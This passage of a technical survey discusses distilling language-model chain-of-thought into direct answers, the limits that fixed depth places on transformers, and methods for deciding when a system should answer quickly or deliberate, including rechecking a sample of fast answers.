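Most questions that pass the filter are ones the slow method answers consistently. The filter also replaces eight answers with one, so the model never trains on two different answers to the same question.

The filter is much weaker for yes-or-no questions. If the slow method is equally likely to produce "yes" or "no", one answer still appears in at least five runs in 73% of cases, and the filter discards only the ties.

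When Yu and colleagues trained without the filter, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 87.5% on last letters and from 81.3% to 78.6% on trivia with a biased hint. The model still learned a good deal without the filter. It's unclear how much of the filter's benefit came from consistency itself, because answers on which the runs agree are also more likely to be correct. Separating the two effects would require training on answers that were consistent but wrong.

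The filter for judging responses was different. The model judged each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and the pair passed only if the same response won both times. Repeated runs in one order could all agree because the model favours whichever response comes first. Swapping the order exposes this bias, so training on the pairs that passed taught the model to ignore order. On pairs like those in training, the distilled judge changed its verdict with the order 12% of the time, compared with 30% for the slow method and 57% for direct answers.

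A mistake that every run makes will pass either filter. Agreement among the runs also doesn't show that the fast policy's input contains all the facts the answer depends on. That problem didn't arise at Meta, where the slow and fast versions of the model received the same questions.

### Why the mathematics may have failed

Distillation could have failed on mathematics for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. If the training answers were inconsistent or wrong, consistent and correct answers should help. If the training was too short or badly designed, the same network should succeed with better training. If the problems need more successive steps than the network's layers can perform, only a deeper network or written steps will help.

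Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct. Yu and colleagues filtered the training questions but kept 7,461 of roughly 7,500, although a single run of the slow method was right only about half the time. They evidently accepted the most common answer from ten runs even when the runs disagreed widely.

Meta's model also had little training data. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) trained models on 378,000 problems of the same kind, also without written steps. GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million weights, then got 13% right on GSM8K, and Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion, got 38%. Meta's 70-billion-weight model got 7%. The comparison is between different models in two papers, but it makes depth an unlikely explanation for most of Meta's failure.

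### Removing the steps gradually

Deng and colleagues tested a more gradual way to remove the steps. They first trained a model to write out its working, then repeatedly cut a few tokens from the beginning of the working and retrained the model, until only the answer was left. For 12 × 34, the model would first learn to multiply 12 by 4 and by 30 and write 48 + 360. Once it no longer writes the 48, it still has to take it into account to reach 408.

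| Task and model | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| School mathematics, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| School mathematics, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| School mathematics, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

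A network trained on multiplication problems scored 29% when it had never seen the intermediate steps and 100% when it had. The network, problems and correct answers were the same in both cases, so neither inconsistent mapping nor a lack of layers can explain the difference.

The training was sensitive to how the working was removed, though. Removing 8 tokens in each pass through the data worked for seven-digit multiplication, but removing 16 failed. Removing the working from the end instead of the beginning also gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can spread the early calculations across the digits of the question, but has to fit the later ones, which depend on them, into the few positions just before the answer.

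Each cut also changed what the model had to produce, and accuracy sometimes fell to zero. To help the model recover, the researchers reset the training algorithm's running estimates. About 2% of the time, they also removed extra tokens early to make the next cut less abrupt. Even so, just one of two nine-digit runs learned the task, though the runs differed only in their random starting point.

GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps of 11-digit multiplication without writing them out. A partly trained version that still wrote some of them was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing them all. A developer can therefore distill part of a deliberation and leave the rest written out.

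### Four-digit multiplication

The 9,000 four-digit numbers make 81 million ordered pairs to multiply. Each pair has exactly one right answer, so the mapping is perfectly consistent. But the 808,000 training examples cover only about 1% of the pairs, or 2% if a model treats a × b and b × a as the same problem. A model that had only memorised those answers would fail on nearly every new pair, so one that gets them all right must have learned a procedure.

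The consistency that helps here is in the products of single digits and the rule for combining them. Training on answers alone doesn't show the model these smaller steps, so it has to learn them from their combined effect on the final digits.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined where this goes wrong. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ be the digits of the two numbers. Then digit *k* of the product is

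*c*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10

where *s*ₖ is the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*, and *r*ₖ₋₁ is the amount carried from the previous digit. For 12 × 34:

1. *s*₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0.
2. *s*₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. *s*₂ = 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carried 1 makes 4. The answer is 408.

When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the middle digits of the answer are the hardest. The rightmost digit depends on one product of two digits, while the fourth from the right depends on ten, including those that affect it only through carries. Models trained only on answers quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. They never learned the four digits in between.

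Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network with written steps that they gradually removed, and it got 100% right. When trained on answers alone, the two-layer network got less than 1% right, and so did a 12-layer network. The obstacle was therefore the training rather than a lack of layers.

The researchers also worked out how the successful network multiplies. Its first layer reads pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network trained on answers alone had not formed these connections.

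In a further test, they gave the network no written steps but added a second training task, predicting *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁ for each digit. It then learned to multiply perfectly. The extra task still hints at the intermediate values, but the result shows that the network doesn't need to practise writing the working first.

Training on answers alone can do nearly as well with a larger model and more suitable data. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on four-digit multiplication after training on both shorter and longer problems. The layout of the digits may matter too. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers only because they read digits in a line. A network with 321 parameters can multiply when the products are arranged in a grid. However, that network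 repeats a small local operation many times, so the result doesn't show what a single pass can do.

### Hiding part of the reasoning

Another approach hides some or all of the teacher model's reasoning from the student model. *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, ICML 2026) uses Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a student about an eighth of its size. The student learns to produce the solution given 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's reasoning. The paper compares ordinary training on the teacher's text with training on text the student writes itself.

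*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher is given the problem and the first part of a reasoning trace, while the student is given only the problem. The student generates a response, and training compares its probabilities with the teacher's at each token. If *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for a token *v* and *p*(*v*) is the teacher's, training reduces the sum of *q*(*v*) × log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)) over all tokens. This heavily penalises the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Because the teacher's probabilities depend on the partial reasoning trace, the student learns to respond as if that trace were in its own input.

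These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the average length of the response in tokens.

| | School mathematics | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, full reasoning | 94.2% (2,332) | 91.9% (6,185) |
| Student before training | 86.1% (258) | 29.2% (1,576) |
| Student, first 70% of the reasoning hidden | 92.9% (1,124) | 97.5% (3,274) |
| Student, all of it hidden | 91.4% (302) | 11.5% (67) |

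On the mathematics problems, the student model learned to replace a long deliberation with a short one. This wasn't full distillation, because a 300-token response has plenty of room to work through a problem. On harder competition problems the short deliberation wasn't enough, and the student got 18% right while the teacher got 61%.

For comparison, Kalwar and colleagues also used ordinary training, giving the student the teacher's finished solutions without any reasoning. It then coloured 88.7% of new graphs correctly in about 68 tokens. It can't have memorised them, because there are more than a trillion graphs of that size. The network could evidently colour graphs of this kind without a long trace, at least when it could read the colours it had already assigned. Kalwar and colleagues conclude from the 11.5% that models can't fully internalise graph colouring, but this comparison points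 to a different explanation.

The model had learned a narrow skill. Its accuracy fell to 11% on one type of denser graph that needed six colours, and to 26% on another. It got no school mathematics problems right and kept writing until it ran out of space. The student with the other kind of training still got 87% of them right.

Inconsistency may have contributed to the 11.5%. A graph has many correct colourings, since swapping red and blue throughout gives another correct one. The teacher's predictions are based on the particular colouring in the trace, which the student doesn't have. If the student starts on a different colouring, the teacher's next colour may not fit. A finished solution avoids this problem because its first colours show which colouring to continue. Kalwar and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by using puzzles with only one solution.

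### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A transformer runs through the same layers once for every token it produces. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from that result. A model that has to answer directly gets a single pass, or a few if the answer has several tokens.

Theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output. It measures how many steps have to happen one after another, however many can run side by side. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, have proved results about transformers with a fixed number of layers:

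| | Assumed numerical precision | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows slowly (logarithmically) with the length of the input | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ | A polynomial number of steps covers every problem solvable in polynomial time |
| Li and colleagues | A fixed number of bits | Only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰ | *T* steps cover every problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve |

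AC⁰ and TC⁰ both contain problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve. TC⁰ circuits can also use gates that check whether most of their inputs are on. The results for networks that write out their steps need further assumptions. In Li and colleagues' result, for example, the network's internal representation of each token has to grow slowly as the input gets longer.

These theorems concern questions that keep getting longer while the number of layers stays the same, so they don't show that a particular model must fail on a particular short question. In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the claim that written steps add power also assumes that some polynomial-time problems lie outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved. The theorems are about which solutions a network can represent, so they don't show that training will find one.

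Whether the theory rules out long multiplication in one pass depends on the assumed precision, because TC⁰ circuits can multiply numbers of any length and AC⁰ circuits cannot. Neither theorem applies to four-digit numbers.

A third result, by Chen, Peng and Wu, shows without any unproved assumption that a transformer cannot carry out a sufficiently long chain of dependent operations once the input is long enough for the transformer's size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that, for a 28-layer model with 7 billion weights, this input length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits, so the theorem does not apply to any prompt a person could write.

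In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind calculated an upper limit on the number of operations that could run in sequence between one readable token and the next. The limit is 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the prompt adds only 8 operations in the smallest model. The true depth could be far lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing. They also had to limit the circuit's size, because a big enough circuit could hold a table of every possible answer.

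Depth seems to be increasing slowly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a related measure and find that it mostly follows the number of layers in openly available models and has grown little in recent years. Some newer designs avoid the limit by feeding the network's internal state back in as input. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes several of these methods, which save text by adding successive steps without writing them in words, though the model is still deliberating.

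The length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how many sequential steps a problem needs. The written working for nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, yet Deng and colleagues trained a 12-layer network to answer without writing it out. Most of the working is products that don't depend on one another, so the network can compute them in parallel. The lookups in Christiano and colleagues' table puzzle can't be computed this way because they depend on one another.

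### What models solve without written steps

Kurtulush tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, asking each question once with a limit of 32 tokens for most answers and once with room for written steps. On GSM8K, the models got 14% to 40% right without written steps and 74% to 94% with them. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, written steps added less than 5 percentage points.

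Direct accuracy also fell as the problems needed more successive steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed about the same. Limited depth could explain this, but so could a lack of practice at answering such problems directly. Gradually removing the written steps during training raised Mistral 7B's direct accuracy from 38% to 51% without adding a layer. Kurtulush didn't retrain the models, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The models tested are also well behind the strongest ones of 2026.

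The simplest test of multi-step reasoning is a question that chains two facts. Suppose a model has learned that a supplier ships through Bilbao and that a strike closed the city's port in March. To answer directly whether the strike affected the supplier, the model has to retrieve the port and then use it to retrieve the strike.

Models often fail to combine two facts without written steps, even when they know both. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models couldn't have already seen the combined answer. Without written steps, they couldn't combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one was real. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) investigates similar failures with chains of up to four facts.

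Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't necessarily help. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives the birth years of three people, such as Ann, and then describes three more only by comparison, for example that Ben was born in the same year as Ann. The model must then say when Ben was born. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, did not reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing among the three years.

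Inconsistency can't be the cause, because the facts in the prompt completely determine the answer. A shortage of layers is also unlikely. A model with 8 billion weights typically has about 32 layers, and Singh and colleagues' small network needed only two to find a matching item and copy its label. The cause may be where the network stores its facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models retrieved the linking fact, such as the port, but the higher layers often failed to use it. If the network stores the fact about the strike only in its lower layers, processing will already be past those layers by the time the network has retrieved the port.

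Distillation has an advantage over general training here because its examples include the answer that comes from combining the two facts. A policy trained on "did the strike affect this supplier?" can learn the answer for that supplier directly. For a supplier outside the training set, it has to chain the two facts itself, and the failures with invented facts suggest that knowing each fact isn't enough for it to do that.

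## Deciding when to answer fast and when to deliberate

A system with both a fast policy and a slow process can choose between them case by case. For example, it might answer directly about suppliers that appeared in training and deliberate about the rest.

Deliberation is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors to justify its cost. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, turn this into a break-even rule. Suppose the fast policy takes one step and is right with probability *r*, while the slow process takes *m* steps and is right with probability *a*. A wrong answer costs as much as *L* steps. A fast answer then costs 1 + *L*(1 − *r*) on average, and a slow one costs *m* + *L*(1 − *a*), so the fast answer is the better choice when

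*r* > *a* − (*m* − 1)/*L*

Suppose the slow process takes 21 steps and is right 95% of the time. If an error is as bad as taking 100 extra steps, a fast answer is good enough when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If an error is as bad as taking 1,000 extra steps, the threshold rises to 93%.

But *r* varies from question to question, and the system can't observe it directly, so it needs some signal of how likely the fast answer is to be right.

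### Control by the less uncertain system

Animals seem to face a similar choice. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) starts from experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. The experimenters later make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and test the rats without delivering food. Rats that had moderate training press the lever much less than before, while those that had extensive training keep pressing.

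Daw and colleagues' explanation is that the brain has two ways to estimate how valuable an action is. Tree search works out the likely consequences step by step. A cache stores a single number for each action in each situation, with no record of which food the action produces. Each method also has a variance, which measures how uncertain its estimate is. The rule for choosing between them is:

- Use the tree-search estimate if its variance is smaller than the cache's.
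- Otherwise, use the cached estimate.

Early in training, tree search gives more certain estimates than the cache because it makes better use of limited experience. The cache's estimates become more certain with practice, while tree search still adds a little computational error at each step. For the lever press, which is two steps from the food, the cache's estimates eventually become more certain. In simulations, tree search kept control of the action nearest the food. It also kept control when two actions led to two different foods, because each action had then been practised less. Both results match the behaviour of rats, although the evidence about the action nearest the food is weaker.

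The rule works badly just after a change. Suppose the cached value of pressing the lever is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and tree search, taking the illness into account, gives 0.1 with a variance of 0.02 (invented figures). The rule selects 0.9. The cached value can't reflect the change until the animal presses the lever and experiences the result, even if the animal already knows the food is bad.

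The rule also saves no effort as it stands because, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, both systems in this model have to finish before the more certain one takes control. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a later review, calls the idea a natural account of how habits form but says that arbitration needs much more work. To save computation, an AI system needs a signal that is available before it deliberates.

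### Agreement, confidence and distance

The simplest method is to draw several answers from the fast policy and deliberate if they differ. This takes little compute when direct answers are short. In Yu and colleagues' judging task, five direct answers would take about 20 tokens, compared with about 2,100 for the slow method. But agreement among fast answers differs from the agreement among slow answers that Yu and colleagues used to filter their training data. A policy trained on one answer per question may repeat that answer every time, even if the slow runs were divided.

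Another signal is confidence, such as the probability that the model assigns to its answer. If confidence is calibrated, the system can compare it directly with the break-even threshold. Calibrated means, for example, that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. However, calibration is an average over the questions used to measure it, so a model can be well calibrated overall and still be far too confident about one kind of question.

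The system can also measure how far a question is from those it has already handled. vCache, which *MVR-cache* (2026) describes, does this for stored answers from a language model. It estimates the probability that the nearest stored question has the right answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*s* − *t*)))

where *s* is the similarity between the two questions, *t* is the similarity at which the probability is 50%, and γ determines how steeply it rises. vCache fits *t* and γ separately for each stored question. If *t* were 0.85 and γ were 40, a similarity of 0.95 would give a probability of 98%, and 0.90 would give 88%.

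vCache decides when to reuse an answer and guarantees that its error rate stays within a limit the user chooses. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) gives two conditions for this guarantee: the curve must have the right shape, and questions must arrive independently from a distribution that doesn't change.

### Models that learn when to reason

Instead of setting a threshold by hand, developers can train the model to choose. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, did this with two small reasoning models and 40,000 mathematics problems:

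1. The model attempts each problem several times. About half of the attempts begin with a long chain of thought, and the others skip it.
2. A correct answer earns 1 point, and skipping the long reasoning earns a bonus of 0.05.
3. Training makes skipping more likely on problems where it costs less than 5 percentage points of accuracy.

The model originally reasoned at length on every attempt, so the researchers had to force it to skip the reasoning on some of them. Otherwise it would never have learned when skipping worked.

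Across three sets of problems, the 1.5-billion-weight model's responses became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The 7-billion-weight model's responses became 40% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The smaller model skipped long reasoning on 87% of school problems but only 40% of olympiad-level ones. Choosing when to reason at length may not explain the higher accuracy, though, because a method that always used reasoning but penalised length raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.0 points.

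Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model to choose between answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, tried to reduce the computation needed for training by adjusting only the first token of the response, which selects the mode. They estimate that this takes about 2% of the computation needed to train AdaptThink. All three studies used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

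| Method | Size of model | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy with switch | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 billion weights | 80.6% | 82.0% | 64% |
| Kassenaar and colleagues | 1.5 billion weights | 79.6% | 78.2% | 41% |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 96.6% | 90.5% | 42% |

The low-compute method lost more accuracy on harder problems. Averaged over MATH-500 and two sets of olympiad-level problems, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 62.0%, while the model used only 23% fewer tokens. Most of the loss came from a preliminary stage that taught the model the two modes.

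Other switches also skip much of the reasoning. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) report that their model used long reasoning 50% to 90% less often on several benchmarks. The method in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skips it on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems.

These figures overstate how often a model can answer without deliberation. When Zhang and colleagues' models skipped the long reasoning, the smaller model's responses still averaged 826 tokens and the larger model's averaged 426, so the switches mostly select between short and long deliberation.

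A switch is also hard to learn if the choice between modes rarely matters. Kassenaar and colleagues first tried a two-way switch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Within 30 to 50 training steps, the model was always choosing the same mode. Correct solutions took only about 300 tokens, and more reasoning didn't help on the puzzles the model failed, so the choice of mode mattered on almost no puzzles.

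The probability that the model assigns to the short mode can serve as a measure of confidence. In an early test, Kim and colleagues used the short mode whenever this probability was at least 0.75. The model answered 62 of the 500 problems this way and got 94% of them right. With the threshold lowered to 0.70, it answered 155 problems this way and got 90% right. But they found that the probability was only weakly related to correctness, and that the relation varied between datasets.

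### Three difficult cases

All four signals can catch ordinary mistakes, such as inconsistent answers to an unfamiliar question. They are less reliable when the fast policy gives the same wrong answer every time, when a rule has changed since training, or when an unusual detail changes the answer to a familiar-looking question.

| Signal | Consistently wrong answer | Rule changed after training | Unusual detail |
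|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | Fails | Fails | Fails unless the detail changes some samples |
| Calibrated confidence | Weak | Fails until someone measures calibration again | Fails unless the detail lowers confidence |
| Distance from training cases | Fails if the question is familiar | Fails if the question looks the same | Fails if the detail barely affects similarity |
| Learned switch | Works only if training showed that reasoning helps | Fails until retraining | Works only if training taught the model to notice such details |

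In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consistently wrong answers to trivia and science questions. They counted an error as consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original answer. They scored several signals on how well they separated errors from correct answers. A score of 1 means errors always look more suspicious than correct answers on that signal, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

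| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Agreement often did worse than guessing because the model repeated these errors every time but sometimes varied its correct answers. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may have different error rates, but a signal based on agreement can't detect an error the model makes every time.

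A learned switch can do better here if it is trained on known correct answers, as in mathematics. It can then learn which kinds of question the fast process usually gets wrong and the slow process usually gets right. If the slow process supplies the training answers and makes the same mistake as the fast one, training won't teach the switch to avoid the fast answer.

A changed rule is harder still to detect. If a court narrows the meaning of a "reasonable" delay, a question about a late delivery can look the same as before. The fast policy then gives the same answer with the same confidence, the nearest training case is just as close, and the switch makes the same choice. Adding the new ruling to the input could change all four signals, but someone has to know about the ruling to add it.

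When a question contains an unusual detail, the information is already in the input. A delivery question might resemble hundreds of others except for one sentence saying that the buyer asked for the delay. That sentence barely changes the overall similarity, but it may reverse the answer. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes this kind of failure in GPTCache, which returned a stored answer because a new request closely resembled an old one, even though the two needed different answers.

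Language models make similar mistakes without an explicit store of answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on riddle-like problems with literal answers. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of them, which suggests that memory contributed to the higher average on riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a small change to a familiar puzzle can sharply reduce accuracy. Neither result shows that longer reasoning would fix the problem, since it can miss the same detail.

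### Rechecking a sample of fast answers

A changed rule may leave every signal the same, so the system also needs to check some answers that look safe. It can run the slow process on a random sample of the questions it answered fast and compare the results. Checking only low-confidence answers would miss confident errors. vCache has a similar gap because it can check a stored answer only when it calls the language model, and it calls the model only when it does not use the stored answer.

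Suppose a change affects 2% of questions and the system rechecks 1% of its fast answers. The chance that a question is affected and its answer rechecked is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. The system therefore rechecks its first affected answer after 5,000 questions on average. By then it has answered about 100 affected questions. It needs about 15,000 questions to have a 95% chance of rechecking at least one affected answer.

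Rechecking 10% would reduce the average wait to 500 questions and the number of affected answers to about 10. Either way, the system runs the slow process about 50 times before it reaches an affected answer. Rechecking more often finds the change sooner, but uses more compute for as long as nothing changes. In Yu and colleagues' judging task, rechecking 1% of answers would add an average of about 21 tokens to each four-token answer, for a total of 25, or about 1% of what the slow method uses.

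One mismatch doesn't prove that a rule has changed, because fast and slow answers sometimes differ anyway. If they normally differ on 5% of questions, the change raises this to about 7%. If 1% of questions are rechecked, it would take roughly 50,000 questions to distinguish this increase clearly from chance.

Keeping separate records for each type of question can reveal a change sooner, because a new rule usually affects a few types heavily. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping a score for each stored answer. In their example, each failure adds 7 points and each success subtracts 1, with a minimum score of zero. The system stops using the answer when the score reaches a threshold. At a 5% failure rate, a score above zero falls by an average of 0.6 points per check. If a change raises the failure rate to 25%, the score rises by an average of 1 point per check. If failures added only 1 point,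 the score would still fall by an average of half a point per check after the change, because successes would still be more common than failures.

With a threshold that gives one false alarm in about 160,000 checks, the weighted score detects this change after about 41 checks. If 1% of uses are rechecked, that takes about 4,100 uses of the stored answer. Zhou and colleagues also tested their approach on questions about facts that they edited during the test. In one case, an edit reduced a stored answer's accuracy from 100% to 37%, and their method detected this on the fourth check. With simple vote counts, the system never removed the answer and gave 2,427 outdated replies, compared with 29 under the new method.

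Rare questions are difficult to check this way because the rules may change before the system has seen enough examples. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematical model, if a type makes up a share π of all questions, the system has to deliberate on at least about 1 − e^(−Θ/π) of them to stay safe. Θ increases with how often the facts change and decreases as the system checks more answers. If Θ is 0.001, a type that makes up 10% of questions needs deliberation about 1% of the time, while one that makes up 0.1% needs it 63% of the time. A mapping therefore has to stay consistent long enough for the system to confirm it.

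If the developer knows about a change, the system can, without waiting for rechecks, send every affected type of question to the slow process until it has new answers. Zhou and colleagues do this too, but still use the score to catch changes that nobody announced.

Their tests used known correct answers or ran the code to see if it worked, whereas a recheck by the slow process only shows whether two answers differ. The recheck will miss an error if the slow process also relies on the old law, if the fast policy learned the mistake from the slow process, or if both overlook the sentence about the buyer's request. Rechecking more answers won't reveal these shared errors.

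A different model may catch some of these errors. Of the questions Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve error detection by having another model read the answer. But the two models can still agree on a wrong answer if both learned the old law or neither has the new ruling. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the system, such as the ruling itself or the outcome of a real case.
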